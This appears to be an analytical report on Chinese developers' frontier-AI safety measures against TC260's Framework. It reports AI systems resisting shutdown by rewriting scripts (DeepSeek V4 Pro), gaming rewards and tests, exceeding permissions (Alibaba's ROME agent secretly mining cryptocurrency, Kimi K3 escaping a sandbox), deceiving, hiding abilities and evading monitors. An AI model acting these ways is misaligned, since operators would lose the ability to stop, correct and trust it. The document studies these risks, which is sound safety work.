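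### Kimi K3 and "minimal human oversight"

Moonshot AI promotes Kimi K3's autonomy as a selling point. In its list of key features, it says the model sustains long engineering sessions and coordinates command-line tools while "operating with minimal human oversight". The examples range from compiler development to chip design.

Moonshot's line presents less oversight as an advantage, but it does not contradict the Framework's principle of human control, because an agent can work alone for hours and still leave critical decisions to people. The line is marketing, and readers cannot tell from a feature list whether Moonshot tested K3 for deception or resistance to shutdown. Moonshot also published a technical report with the weights.

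Kimi K3's licence is stricter than Zhipu's usual one, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, another DeepLearning.AI item, published when the weights came out. The restrictions that TechInformed describes are commercial. Large companies that sell access to the model need a separate agreement with Moonshot, and products above a certain size must carry its branding. Neither condition limits what a user may do with an agent.

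Outside testers criticised K3 within weeks of its launch. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) examined its hacking ability, and TechInformed reports that the two government bodies found its safeguards had not stopped it from attempting offensive operations. The sandbox escape followed in August. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that UK AISI had built the sandbox but did not run that test. Frontier Security, an American research company, ran it with the institute's free software and concluded that K3 lacked cyber controls. K3 did not attack other companies' websites after the escape.

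It is unclear whether Moonshot responded directly to either finding. The closest it came to a response was in October, with its next model, though the company is not reported to have linked this to the findings.

### What Moonshot removed from K3.1 Pro

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 4 November, another gap of 11 days. This time it had changed the model itself. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, the company removed cyber-related data from the training material and cyber tasks from the reinforcement learning environments, but kept general coding skills.

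To measure the effect, Moonshot compared K3.1 Pro with a similar version that lacked these measures. On the company's own benchmark, which involves finding and exploiting flaws in a controlled environment, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% and the unrestricted version scored 90.5%. K3.1 Pro still did better than its predecessor.

The measure therefore only slowed the growth in the hacking ability of Moonshot's models. K3.1 Pro is a better tool for attackers than K3, though not as good as Moonshot could have made it. The result also suggests that much of hacking is ordinary programming. A model that understands code well enough to repair it can often work out how to break it, and Moonshot did not want to sell a model that was bad at code.

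The comparison is nevertheless the best safety evidence that either company has published. It isolates one measure and quantifies its effect, and the result is not especially flattering. Zhipu has published nothing similar for its three layers of protection.

Unlike Zhipu's screening and monitoring, this measure remains in effect after the developer releases the weights. It has the same limits as the weapons filtering that TC260 recommends, because an attacker could retrain the model or give it documents on hacking.

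Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This standard is relative, so its effect depends on which models count as the frontier. If closed and restricted models such as Mythos 5 count, Moonshot could keep its word and still let anyone download a model nearly as capable as Mythos 5, which almost nobody can use. The limit would also rise every time an American laboratory improved its best model. Comparing each new model with the strongest one already available for download would be a stricter test, and Moonshot could apply it before each release.

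As with Zhipu, Moonshot is not reported to have cited the Framework. Reuters instead mentions draft Chinese export controls from the week before the announcement, which would ban the export of AI technology for generating and mutating malware and restrict AI tools that help find vulnerabilities. Reuters does not attribute this connection to Moonshot. The draft can hardly have caused the decision, because Moonshot must have filtered the data well before it had a finished model to announce, though the company could have known what was coming. Framework 3.0, published less than six weeks before the announcement, was probably also too late to have prompted the filtering.

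### The nearest provisions in the Framework

The table sets each measure beside the closest provision. The matches are a reading of the texts, since neither company has claimed them.

| Measure | Closest Framework provision | Mainly addresses | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu's two-week hold, with partner testing | Assessing flaws that spread from open models (2.0) | Misuse | Ends |
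| Zhipu's screening of requests and verified access | Tracing how people use a system (1.0) | Misuse | Lost for downloaded copies |
| Zhipu's monitoring of the model's work | Incident monitoring and response (all versions) | Both | Lost for downloaded copies |
| Zhipu's training to refuse malicious tasks | Attackers' use of AI (a risk in all versions) | Misuse | Remains, but users can remove it |
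| Zhipu's precautions against cheating in tests | Models that break rules to reach a goal (3.0) | Loss of control | Not a safeguard for users |
| Moonshot's removal of cyber data | Excluding sensitive data from training (1.0 and 2.0) | Misuse, and escape indirectly | Remains, unless users retrain |

Some of these measures match the framework only loosely. Zhipu was worried about a known ability, while TC260's concern about open models was hidden defects. Zhipu also went further than version 2.0, which was in force in August and doesn't recommend that developers delay a release. Moonshot limited hacking with a method that TC260 recommends for weapons data, in a clause that doesn't mention hacking.

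The measures against misuse address danger that starts with the user's request. Entry 2.2.3(c) of version 3.0 covers a different case, in which a programmer might ask an agent to repair a failing payment system and the agent breaks into a neighbouring server to copy a password it needs. Request filters, training to refuse malicious tasks and identity checks would not prevent this, because neither the request nor the programmer is malicious. Of Zhipu's safeguards, only live monitoring would have a good chance of detecting the break-in, and anyone running a downloaded copy would have to set up that monitoring themselves.

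Moonshot's measure does a little better here, because an agent that knows less about hacking will fail more often when it tries to break into the server or out of a sandbox, whatever its reason for trying. But it may try just as readily, and rewriting a shutdown script takes only the general coding skills that Moonshot deliberately kept.

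## DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance: the public record

As far as outsiders know, DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance have not held back or altered a model because of a frontier risk. The public evidence about them is mostly papers, staffing decisions and a founder's leaked remarks, and most of it concerns content safety. The items that bear on loss of control are DeepSeek's work on agents that game their training rewards, an Alibaba report about an agent that misbehaved during training, and a department ByteDance announced in October 2026.

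Companies' own labels are a poor guide to which items bear on loss of control. In the table, an item does so if it could reveal or reduce a model's tendency to act outside its operators' instructions. Content safety concerns what a model tells its users, and ordinary quality concerns its accuracy and usefulness.

| Developer | Item | Bears mainly on |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Safety report on R1, September 2025 | Content safety |
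| DeepSeek | Reward gaming in R1's training | Ordinary quality |
| DeepSeek | Work on reward gaming by agents, 2026 | Loss of control, in part |
| Alibaba | Help with drafting Framework 2.0 | Loss of control, on paper |
| Alibaba | Oyster-I and Qwen3Guard, September 2025 | Content safety |
| Alibaba | Report on the ROME agent, December 2025 | Loss of control |
| Alibaba and ByteDance | Withdrawal of chatbot features, July 2026 | Content safety |
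| ByteDance | AI data and safety department, August 2026 | Ordinary quality |
| ByteDance | Alignment and preparedness department, October 2026 | Loss of control and weapons knowledge, as announced |

### DeepSeek's safety report on R1

DeepSeek released R1 and its weights in January 2025. A fuller paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Nature* that September and included a detailed safety report. According to *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (Gibney, 2025), DeepSeek clarified its account of the model's safety after comments from peer reviewers. At least some of the evidence postdates the release, since DeepSeek took its scores on several public benchmarks from an independent site in April 2025, about three months after releasing the model.

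DeepSeek tested R1 with and without the filter that protects its own service. The filter compares each user's message with a list of sensitive keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the exchange to another model, DeepSeek-V3, along with eleven safety standards. V3 checks whether the answer breaks any of them, and the system can then withdraw the answer.

For the main test, DeepSeek's staff wrote 20 Chinese questions on each of 28 kinds of harm and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120. OpenAI's GPT-4o sorted the answers into safe, unsafe and refused, and in a sample its labels matched those of human graders more than 95% of the time. The team also combined the questions with jailbreak prompts from a collection of 2,232, and separately translated the test into 50 languages. It also ran six public benchmarks, including HarmBench, which covers harmful requests and copyright.

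| Test | R1 alone | R1 with filter | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers, main test (lower is better) | 25.2% | 8.5% | 22.0% | 10.7% |
| Unsafe answers under jailbreak (lower is better) | 85.9% | 4.3% | 30.4% | 26.2% |
| Safety score in 50 languages (higher is better) | 74.2% | 85.9% | 75.2% | 88.3% |
| HarmBench safety score (higher is better) | 35.0% | 89.3% | 72.7% | 83.3% |

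The scores for GPT-4o and Claude include any filters that OpenAI and Anthropic apply, so the second column gives the fair comparison between those models and DeepSeek's own service. The first column applies to anyone who downloads R1, unless they build their own filter, as DeepSeek advises. Without a filter, the model gave unsafe answers to about six in seven jailbreak attempts.

DeepSeek blames such results on the missing filter, which it says makes open models more vulnerable. But Alibaba's Qwen2.5, which DeepSeek also counts among the vulnerable open models, gave unsafe answers to 29.7% of the jailbreak prompts, not far from Claude's rate, so something about R1 itself must account for much of the gap.

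The filter also makes some of the summary figures look better. DeepSeek writes that R1 handles questions about crime exceptionally well, but without the filter 28.9% of its answers in that category were unsafe. In the test across 50 languages, a refusal earned four points out of five, so a system that refused every question would have scored 80%. R1 with its filter scored 85.9%. On the jailbreak test, the filtered service had a low unsafe rate mostly because it refused 87.3% of the time.

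All 28 kinds of harm concern the content of an answer. They fall into four groups: discrimination, crime, harm to people, and ethics in settings such as families and schools. The paper reports no test of whether R1 would resist shutdown, copy itself or hide its abilities. The closest thing to a rule on deception is the filter's tenth standard, which forbids the assistant to pretend it has done things it cannot do, such as calling a user or transferring files. This protects customers from false promises but would not catch a model that deliberately failed a test.

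DeepSeek had a reasonable excuse for leaving out tests of autonomy, because R1 could not use tools such as search engines or calculators, and a model that only writes text has few ways to escape control. The excuse is weaker for deception, which needs no tools. CAICT has noted that some reasoning models behave better when tested, and such models could easily recognise a set of obviously dangerous questions as a test. DeepSeek may have run other tests privately.

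*Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, by a critic who wants independent audits of such work, also faults the R1 paper for limited safety evaluation. The R1 paper still contains more safety data than most Chinese developers publish. DeepSeek printed the filter's full instructions, reported unfavorable scores for its open weights, and acknowledged that users could retrain the model and weaken its protections. It also warned that a jailbroken R1 could write more workable plans for making explosives because it reasons better.

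DeepSeek has released more capable models since. *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark of reward gaming in coding agents, cites the model card for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which was online by 5 May 2026 and has a title about efficiency with very long inputs. The Future of Life Institute's June review still found little or nothing to assess, though DeepSeek may have tested V4 privately.

### When an agent games its reward

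In the R1 paper, DeepSeek treats reward gaming, or reward hacking, as a problem of training method. During reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers, and training reinforces those that score highly. DeepSeek scored mathematics and code with fixed rules, which are hard to exploit, and general helpfulness with a second model. In one run using the second model, the score kept rising while R1's performance on competitive programming problems fell, because R1 had learned to exploit the scoring model.

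DeepSeek discussed the problem of a model learning to write answers that its grader overrates among the limits of its method and in an appendix on training, outside the safety report. For tasks with no reliable score, it trained R1 on examples prepared by people and stopped reinforcement learning after a few hundred steps. DeepSeek was right to keep this discussion out of the safety report, because a chatbot with this problem is worse but has not taken any action that its operators forbade.

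Reward hacking is more dangerous in agents because they can change their surroundings. The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes agents that exploit the test environment, pretend to have used a tool, or hide their intentions in very long reasoning so that monitors miss them. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were also trying to get a better score. DeepSeek has also worked on mitigating reward hacking in agents, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* featured its methods in the briefing of 15 October 2026.

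A report from Xiaomi, the phone maker, explains how a remedy of this kind can work. In *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's researchers describe agents that had to repair faulty software and instead found the published repair and copied it. The agents passed the tests without showing that they could fix the bug. Xiaomi's remedy has several parts:

- It wrote training examples based on the cheating it had seen and added them before the reinforcement learning stage.
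- It prepared the practice environments to deal with leaked answers and with solutions that an agent could fetch over the network.
- It screened the environments with deliberate attempts to cheat, and audited the agents' behaviour throughout training.

Xiaomi is not one of the five developers, and its methods may differ from DeepSeek's, but they help in judging whether such work counts as a safeguard against loss of control when a developer presents it as ordinary training.

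This work arguably counts because it addresses the rule-breaking in entry 2.1.1(d) of Framework 3.0. A developer that makes its agents less inclined to break rules in this way has reduced the problem, whatever it calls the work.

The objection is that a developer can stop the cheating without removing the agent's inclination to cheat. Suppose an agent learns to copy answers from a code archive, and engineers respond by cutting off its access. Its scores become accurate again, but the agent hasn't learned to respect limits and may use the next loophole it finds. Training on examples of good conduct does more to change the inclination, but it could also teach the agent to cheat less visibly. To find out which happened, developers could give the retrained agent loopholes it had never seen, without telling it that anyone was watching, and publish how often it used them.

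On balance, the work partly addresses loss of control. Changing how an agent behaves when it finds a shortcut bears directly on control, while cleaning up the test environment mainly protects training quality. Without published results on how agents handle unfamiliar loopholes, outsiders cannot tell how much control a developer has gained.

### What DeepSeek's founder has said

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, seldom speaks in public. The longest recent record of his views is a transcript of a meeting with investors on 20 May 2026, which leaked that July. Huxiu published it in *来自微信群的“梁文锋谈话实录”（全文）* (2026), warning that neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed it, that the site had not heard the recording, and that software had transcribed the speech without identifying the speakers.

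If the transcript is accurate, Liang sees the route to artificial general intelligence as a series of stages. DeepSeek has finished the step-by-step reasoning stage and is now working on agents. Next comes continual learning, in which a model keeps learning after its release, then a "singularity" in which models improve themselves, and finally robots. He also said that DeepSeek's strongest future models would be open. Reuters' *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* (2026) reported only that DeepSeek was likely to do this.

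Together, the two plans raise the Framework's concerns more sharply than anything else DeepSeek has made public. If a self-improving model escaped human control, a risk TC260 raises in the preface to version 3.0, a developer that had published its weights could not withdraw it. Liang may have an answer to this, but Huxiu's summary of the meeting has headings on vision, technology, business, computing power and management, and none on safety.

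Chinese coverage of the leak emphasized Liang's "restraint" (克制). In Huxiu's summary this means commercial restraint, though the word could also suggest caution about dangerous systems. DeepSeek sets its prices to recover its hardware costs in ten months and assigns few staff to products. *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak* (Feng, 2026) likewise contrasts Liang's pursuit of an ultimate goal in AI with short-term gain.

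Xiao Qian, a deputy director of Tsinghua University's security centre, gives a more reassuring account in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). She writes that Liang and Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie had both recently discussed artificial general intelligence in public, emphasising long-term development, safety evaluation and responsible deployment. She quotes neither man and describes them together, so it is unclear how much Liang himself emphasised safety. Her argument that Chinese and American laboratories were converging may also have shaped her summary.

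### Alibaba's part in the Framework

Of these three developers, Sheehan and Singer name only Alibaba as appearing in the acknowledgements of version 2.0 of the framework. Neither Alibaba nor the framework's publisher is known to have disclosed which clauses Alibaba's staff worked on or what they argued for.

The contribution matters because most of the measures on loss of control first appeared in version 2.0. The clause on flaws that spread from open models affects Alibaba more than most developers, since many other companies build on Qwen. TC260 is vague about who should look for such flaws. This suits Alibaba as a large publisher of open weights, but it also suits a committee that had many companies to satisfy, and no evidence shows that Alibaba asked for it.

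Alibaba's acknowledged help in writing the advice shows that people at the company knew of the provisions by September 2025, but not that the company follows them. Alibaba would find it hard to argue that the duties belong to somebody else, because it develops Qwen, runs the cloud on which customers use the model, and offers its own assistant to the public. Under TC260's division of responsibility, it is both the developer and the service provider for much of what it sells.

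### Alibaba's safety research

Alibaba's published safety work concentrates on conversations. In *Oyster-I* (2025), a research group at the company argues that safety training relies too heavily on refusals, as if every risky question were an attack. Someone who writes about self-harm may need help, and a refusal could drive them to a worse source. The group trained a model to guide such users towards a safe and useful answer. This work addresses content safety and would not help with an agent that ignored a stop order.

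The Qwen team's guard models have a similar scope. A guard model is a separate, usually smaller model that checks the main model's inputs and outputs. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes models that label text as safe, controversial or unsafe, in categories that include violence, sexual content, personal data, self-harm and politically sensitive topics. One version checks a response as the main model writes it, so a service can stop the response before it is finished.

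A company could adapt this design to watch an agent's commands, since the guard sits outside the model and can interrupt it. But the published categories, like the question banks used for filing, cover harmful text and not an agent's harmful actions.

The main report on the models themselves, the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), covers architecture and training and has no chapter on safety.

### The agent that mined cryptocurrency

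Alibaba researchers have nevertheless published the most direct account of loss of control from any of the five developers. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes an agent model called ROME and the software that trains it. During reinforcement learning, the company's cloud firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers, and the researchers traced the traffic to the agent. Without being asked, it had opened a hidden connection from an Alibaba machine to an outside address and diverted processors from training to mine cryptocurrency.

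The researchers explained the behaviour as a side effect of training an agent to use tools freely. They responded with stricter isolation and with training data meant to teach safer conduct. Their account fits TC260's later description of models that take permissions and outside resources without authorisation, and it predates version 3.0 by almost nine months. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers may have had this account in mind when they praised Alibaba's disclosure of misaligned behaviour.

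The incident came to light when a conventional firewall caught the agent, not through a test. That is a point in favour of ordinary security, but the firewall could only detect behaviour that crossed the network, so an agent that hid its abilities would not have triggered it. Alibaba is not known to have published a planned test for deception, resistance to shutdown or self-replication in its Qwen models, though the ROME report suggests that at least one team there takes such behaviour seriously.

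Two other decisions by Alibaba in 2026 were unrelated to loss of control. The first concerned a supplier's security. Xiao reports that the company banned internal use of Anthropic's Claude after China's national vulnerability database identified what it called a backdoor in the product. In July, Alibaba took Qwen's agent features offline to comply with the new rules on human-like AI services, and ByteDance did the same with Doubao's a few days later, according to Trivium China's *ByteDance joins Ali in pulling AI agents offline* (2026).

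The "agents" that Alibaba and ByteDance withdrew were human-like bots (DeepLearning.AI, *Alibaba and ByteDance quash human-like bots*), which have little to do with agents that run commands on a server. The rules protect users from emotional harm, so the withdrawal is a matter of content safety rather than loss of control. It still shows that both companies can switch off a hosted feature at short notice.

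### ByteDance's department with "safety" in its name

In August 2026 TechNode reported that ByteDance had formed a top-level department for AI data and safety, on the same level as Douyin and Seed, the division that builds its models. Cheng calls it the AI data and security unit in *After Seed and Flow, ByteDance builds a new AI unit around data*. "Safety" and "security" both translate 安全, and neither name describes the department's work well.

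According to Cheng, the department supplies data for all of ByteDance's foundation models. It sets standards, finds and buys data, generates synthetic data, cleans the results and evaluates quality. It grew out of a team of about 100 people that a founding member of TikTok set up in 2023, and ByteDance has since merged several other data teams into it. Its head, Adam Wang (Wang Yinglei), previously ran platform responsibility and live streaming at TikTok. Neither report describes any work on whether models obey their operators, so the department's work counts as ordinary quality work.

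The original team did, however, include security and compliance staff. An undated ByteDance advertisement for a *Model Safety Analyst* sought someone for a global data team at Seed to design and refine safety evaluations and use the results to improve models. Its warning about exposure to harmful material suggests that the job concerned content safety, but the role still shows that data staff at ByteDance can do real safety work.

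A data department could also follow TC260's advice to keep weapons data out of training, since its staff choose and clean the data. Moonshot did similar work when it removed hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data. The reports do not establish whether ByteDance's department filters weapons data. If ByteDance disclosed that it did, the classification would change.

### Seed's alignment and preparedness department

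ByteDance reorganised Seed at about the same time. TechNode reported four new departments in the company's foundation-model team, for pre-training data, reinforcement learning, and the later training of work and chat products. None was for safety. A fifth department, called Seed Model-Alignment & Preparedness, was reported a few weeks later, on 13 October.

ByteDance's Seed has set up a separate department for large-model safety and alignment, led by Yan Lin, who reports to Seed's head, Wu Yonghui, according to Lü (2026), in *字节跳动Seed单独设立大模型安全与对齐部门*. Seed's existing Responsible AI team and part of its chat team joined the department. Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026) summarises an internal email that the Chinese newspaper The Paper obtained. The department is to improve the safety of agents, guard against chemical, biological, radiological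 and nuclear risks, and reduce both misuse and unintended behaviour as models become more autonomous. Its stated goal is for advanced models to complete tasks without exceeding their authorisation.

This remit covers two of the Framework's concerns, weapons knowledge and agents that overstep their permissions, separately from ordinary content moderation. According to its recruitment post, as reported in AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026), Seed plans to build test environments for agents, automate the search for vulnerabilities, and develop tools that monitor and explain what a model does. It sought ten researchers in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose and promised them computing power comparable to that of its frontier-model teams.

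The promise of computing power is the most significant of these, if ByteDance keeps it. Testing an agent for rare misbehaviour means running it thousands of times, which safety teams can't do if they have to queue behind product teams. Ten hires would be few compared with the 20 to 30 full-time technical safety staff that Zhipu reported to the Future of Life Institute, but ByteDance has not disclosed how many people it moved from the older teams.

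The Paper called ByteDance's Seed the first frontier laboratory in China with a separate safety and alignment department. Yang (2026) explains in *字节跳动Seed成立安全与对齐部门，聚焦智能体安全与前沿风险* that Chinese laboratories had mostly left this work to their companies' general compliance systems. Compliance staff check whether a product meets the rules, and no rule covers a model that resists shutdown, so a team inside the laboratory is better placed to look for that behaviour. However, compliance departments at other companies may be running similar tests, so Seed may be first only in having a separate department.

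In *字节Seed单设安全部门*, Zheng notes that ByteDance has not disclosed whether the department takes part in pre-release reviews, or whether it can demand more tests or suspend a feature. Zheng compares this with Anthropic's policy, which ties specific safeguards to specific capability levels, and asks ByteDance to explain which models the evaluations will cover and how a bad result would affect a launch. A department without the authority to demand tests or suspend features could do excellent research and still be unable to stop an unsafe agent from reaching Doubao's users, who numbered 382 million in June.

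Seed's published research is of little help yet in judging the new department. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a Seed paper from March 2025, addressed reward gaming by scoring some answers against known solutions and others with a second model. Like DeepSeek's discussion in the R1 paper, it dealt with models that produce text, so it bears on the quality of that text. The research plans of October 2026 go well beyond that, and Seed has said it will seek independent testing. Published results from those tests, especially for the agents in Doubao and ByteDance's coding tool TRAE, would be much stronger evidence than the department's name.

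## What outside tests show about the five developers' models

The developers have published little about whether their models stay under control, but outsiders can run the models and test this. In November 2026 testers reported that a DeepSeek model had rewritten scripts meant to shut it down, one of the behaviours TC260 describes in version 3.0 of the Framework. Evidence on the other four developers is less direct. It comes from risk indices, simulated scenarios and hacking tests, and many of the models they cover are already out of date.

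### DeepSeek V4 Pro and the shutdown script

DeepSeek paid for Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which compares the 0813 version of the model with an earlier version, 0424, and with Zhipu's GLM-5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The testers designed the evaluation, ran it through the model's API and interpreted the results. The two sides agreed on the fee beforehand, and DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings.

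V4 Pro showed limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly over long periods. But it rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being shut down in 40% of the relevant cases when it ran without guardrails, and in 12% when it ran with them.

Even the lower figure is high for an agent that an operator may need to stop. If an operator gives ten stop orders and each has an independent 12% chance of failing this way, the chance that at least one fails is about 72%. At a 40% failure rate, it is over 99%. The lower figure also applies only to a model with guardrails, so a hospital that downloads V4 Pro and runs it without them should expect a rate closer to 40%.

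Both figures are uncertain because the model often noticed that it was being tested. Concordia AI saw this frequently on two of the standard benchmarks, Agentic-Misalignment and Shutdown-Resistance, and advises caution in interpreting them. The model would sabotage more scripts in real use if it behaved well because it was being tested, but it might sabotage fewer if it treated getting round the script as a puzzle with nothing at stake. Comparing the runs in which the model's reasoning mentions a test with those in which it doesn't would give some idea of the direction of the error.

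When the testers audited their logs, they also found that V4 Pro tended to search for answers directly or exploit weaknesses in the test environment, though few of these attempts amounted to an exact shortcut. This is a mild form of the third case in TC260's text box, where models exploit flaws in a test to raise their scores. DeepSeek has worked on reducing reward gaming by agents, but it may not have applied that work to V4 Pro, and the tendency remained in this version.

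Other results were better for DeepSeek's model. Its dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open and closed models in all five areas tested, and its safety had improved substantially since version 0424. With guardrails on, it was as safe as comparable open-weight models or safer. But jailbreaks that adapted to its defences cut its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100.

### Concordia AI's risk index

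Concordia AI also tracks models over time on its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. At its launch in 2025, the platform covered 15 developers worldwide and four areas: cyberattack, biological risk, chemical risk and loss of control. Models receive a capability score, a safety score and a risk index in these areas, according to Concordia AI's *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*. Models with high capability and low safety are the most worrying.

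Such an index can rise even if a model's safety has not changed. If the index were capability multiplied by the shortfall in safety (Concordia's actual formula may differ), a model with a capability of 40 and a safety score of 70 would have an index of 12 (40 × 0.30). A successor with a capability of 60 and the same safety score would have an index of 18, which is 50% higher.

In the first report, the maximum index for loss of control had risen by 50% in a year, more than in any other area. The rise was 38% for biological risk, 31% for cyberattack and 17% for chemical risk. These figures track the highest index any model had reached so far, so they describe the worst model on the market rather than a typical one.

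In the report, DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen models showed early spikes in cyber, biological and chemical risk, which then declined. Loss of control isn't among the areas where their risk fell. xAI's Grok is the only family the report singles out for a sharp rise in loss-of-control risk, while the GPT and Claude families stayed low throughout.

Loss of control is harder to measure than the other areas, and Concordia AI relies partly on honesty as an early warning. On MASK, an honesty benchmark, only four models scored above 80 out of 100, and 30% of models scored below 50. Honesty is a sensible indicator because a dishonest model may misreport its abilities or intentions. But an agent can rewrite a shutdown script without lying, so a model could do well on MASK and badly on the test that V4 Pro took.

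In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse had improved in the first quarter while safety on loss of control had stagnated. This pattern fits Chinese incentives, since the filing assessment covers refusals but not stop orders. But those incentives can't be the whole explanation, because Concordia's platform also covers American developers, who don't build their products around Chinese filing.

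Then in August Concordia reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. This finding covers developers worldwide without naming firms, so it doesn't show that any of the five developers' models crossed the threshold. The largest increase over the whole previous year had been 50%, and Concordia had launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July, so a change in the tests or the scoring could account for part of the rise.

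### Deception, self-changing agents and self-replication

Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk analysis covers the behaviours in the Framework more fully than Concordia's first index did. For version 1.5, published in February 2026, Liu and colleagues tested 13 models available by the end of January. Six came from four of the five developers: Moonshot's Kimi K2, Zhipu's GLM-4.7, two Qwen3 models from Alibaba, and ByteDance's Seed-OSS and Doubao Seed 1.8. They tested no DeepSeek model.

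The deception tests check whether a model lies under pressure, whether it deliberately underperforms to hide its abilities, and whether training can accidentally make it deceptive. For the last test, which is new, Liu and colleagues trained models further on data that contained a small share of bad examples. They found that 1% to 5% was enough to make the models dishonest on unrelated subjects, and that lowering the share improved honesty only marginally.

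TC260's clause on open models covers inherited flaws, but an open model can also become harmful through later training, even if its developer did nothing wrong. A bank could fine-tune a sound Qwen model on its own records, including a few hundred bad examples, and end up with an assistant that deceives its staff.

The tests of "uncontrolled AI R&D" are narrower than the name suggests. Liu and colleagues mostly studied what they call misevolution, in which an agent changes its own behaviour by storing memories and building tools, whereas TC260's preface to version 3.0 raises concerns about models that recursively improve themselves. For example, an agent might write a script that skips a permission check, save it because it worked, and reuse it on a job where the check was important. Reward gaming and the reuse of unsafe tools persisted at levels the researchers call non-negligible, and written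 safety reminders gave only superficial protection. More reassuringly, agents that took part in Moltbook, an online community for AI agents, did not seem to become less safe as a result.

In the self-replication tests, a model has to install a complete working copy of itself on another machine without human supervision. The February version adds a scenario with scarce resources and repeated threats of termination. This addition is useful because a model that copies itself to avoid termination is much closer to the scenario in version 1.0 of the Framework than one that copies itself when told to.

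Zhou Bowen, who chairs TC260's working group on AI safety, is a co-author. He has already co-authored several tests for deception or self-replication that the committee could draw on if it ever wants a standard one.

### Do the warning signs predict anything?

A model may lie in one test and resist shutdown in another but still be harmless in practice, perhaps because it lacks the skill to do harm undetected. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to combine these results into one score in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*. Most of them work at Tsinghua University or the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, and they cite version 2.0 of the Framework, along with European and Californian law, as a sign that governments want this risk measured.

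One outside study used 29 tasks measuring three factors to test 13 models, including DeepSeek's R1 and V3.2, five Qwen models, GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2.5, but none from ByteDance.

| Factor | What the tasks look for |
|---|---|
| Misaligned motive | Exploring beyond the task, self-preservation, power-seeking, favouring AI over people, sycophancy |
| Harm-enabling capability | Working autonomously, hacking, knowledge useful for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm |
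| Monitoring evasion | Noticing the situation, hiding abilities, deception, persuasion, sabotaging controls |

Huang and colleagues include sycophancy because a model that seeks approval may sacrifice truth or safety to get it. On their view, CAICT's sycophancy test is therefore more relevant to loss of control than it first appears.

The score multiplies three factors: motive, capability and evasion. In an invented example, a model with 0.5 for motive, 0.8 for capability and 0.1 for evasion would score 0.04, while a less capable model with 0.5 on all three would score 0.125, about three times as much. Multiplying suits these factors better than it suits TC260's grading factors, because a capable model with bad motives does less damage if its monitors always catch it.

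To check the score, the researchers built 400 simulated cases in which a model could pursue a harmful aim while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 monitored its actions. They counted a failure only if the model achieved the aim and GPT-4.1 missed it. Across the 13 models, the correlation between score and failure rate was 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect match.

The correlation is strong, but it comes from only 13 models, and a standard calculation puts the plausible range at roughly 0.54 to 0.95. It also fell to 0.57 when the researchers compared individual scenarios as well as models. They built each scenario from the same components as the score, one from each factor, so some agreement between the two was likely. The score might be worse at predicting an incident that nobody designed, such as the Alibaba agent that mined cryptocurrency.

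The clearest finding about the five developers concerns Alibaba's Qwen models, which were more capable and showed stronger misaligned motives with their reasoning mode on than with it off. This comparison is better than most because the underlying model is the same in both cases. The results don't divide neatly between Chinese and American models. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capabilities, but Gemini was more prone to loss of control because it was better at evading monitoring.

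### Government tests of hacking ability

British and American government testers have concentrated on tests of cyberattack ability, which show what a model could do if it escaped human control. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

| Model | Average step reached, out of 32 | ExploitBench score |
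|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | 24% |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 32% |
| Most cyber-capable US models | 28.5 | Significantly higher |

K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven. On ExploitBench, which tests whether models can write working attacks on known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target. The best models did so on about half of the 41 tasks.

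In these tests, the testers told K3 to attack a network that had no active defenders and a deliberate way in. The results therefore show that K3 can carry out an order with a fair degree of autonomy, but not whether it would attack without one. The assessment did not test whether outsiders could hijack an agent built on the model. RANE's *China Moonshot AI escapes sandbox during testing* (2026) reports that K3 did get past the UK institute's sandbox in August, though the OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026) reports that it caused no direct harm.

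The lead of closed models is also shrinking. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that UK AISI found GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched closed models released four to seven months earlier on a set of 70 narrow cyber tests. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. The current gap is somewhat longer for long attacks on whole networks, the kind of task an escaped agent would face. Even so, weak hacking skills are a poor long-term safeguard for a model that anyone can download.

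### From the model to its maker

The tests cover the five developers unevenly. The table leaves out Concordia's monitoring platform, which follows model families over time.
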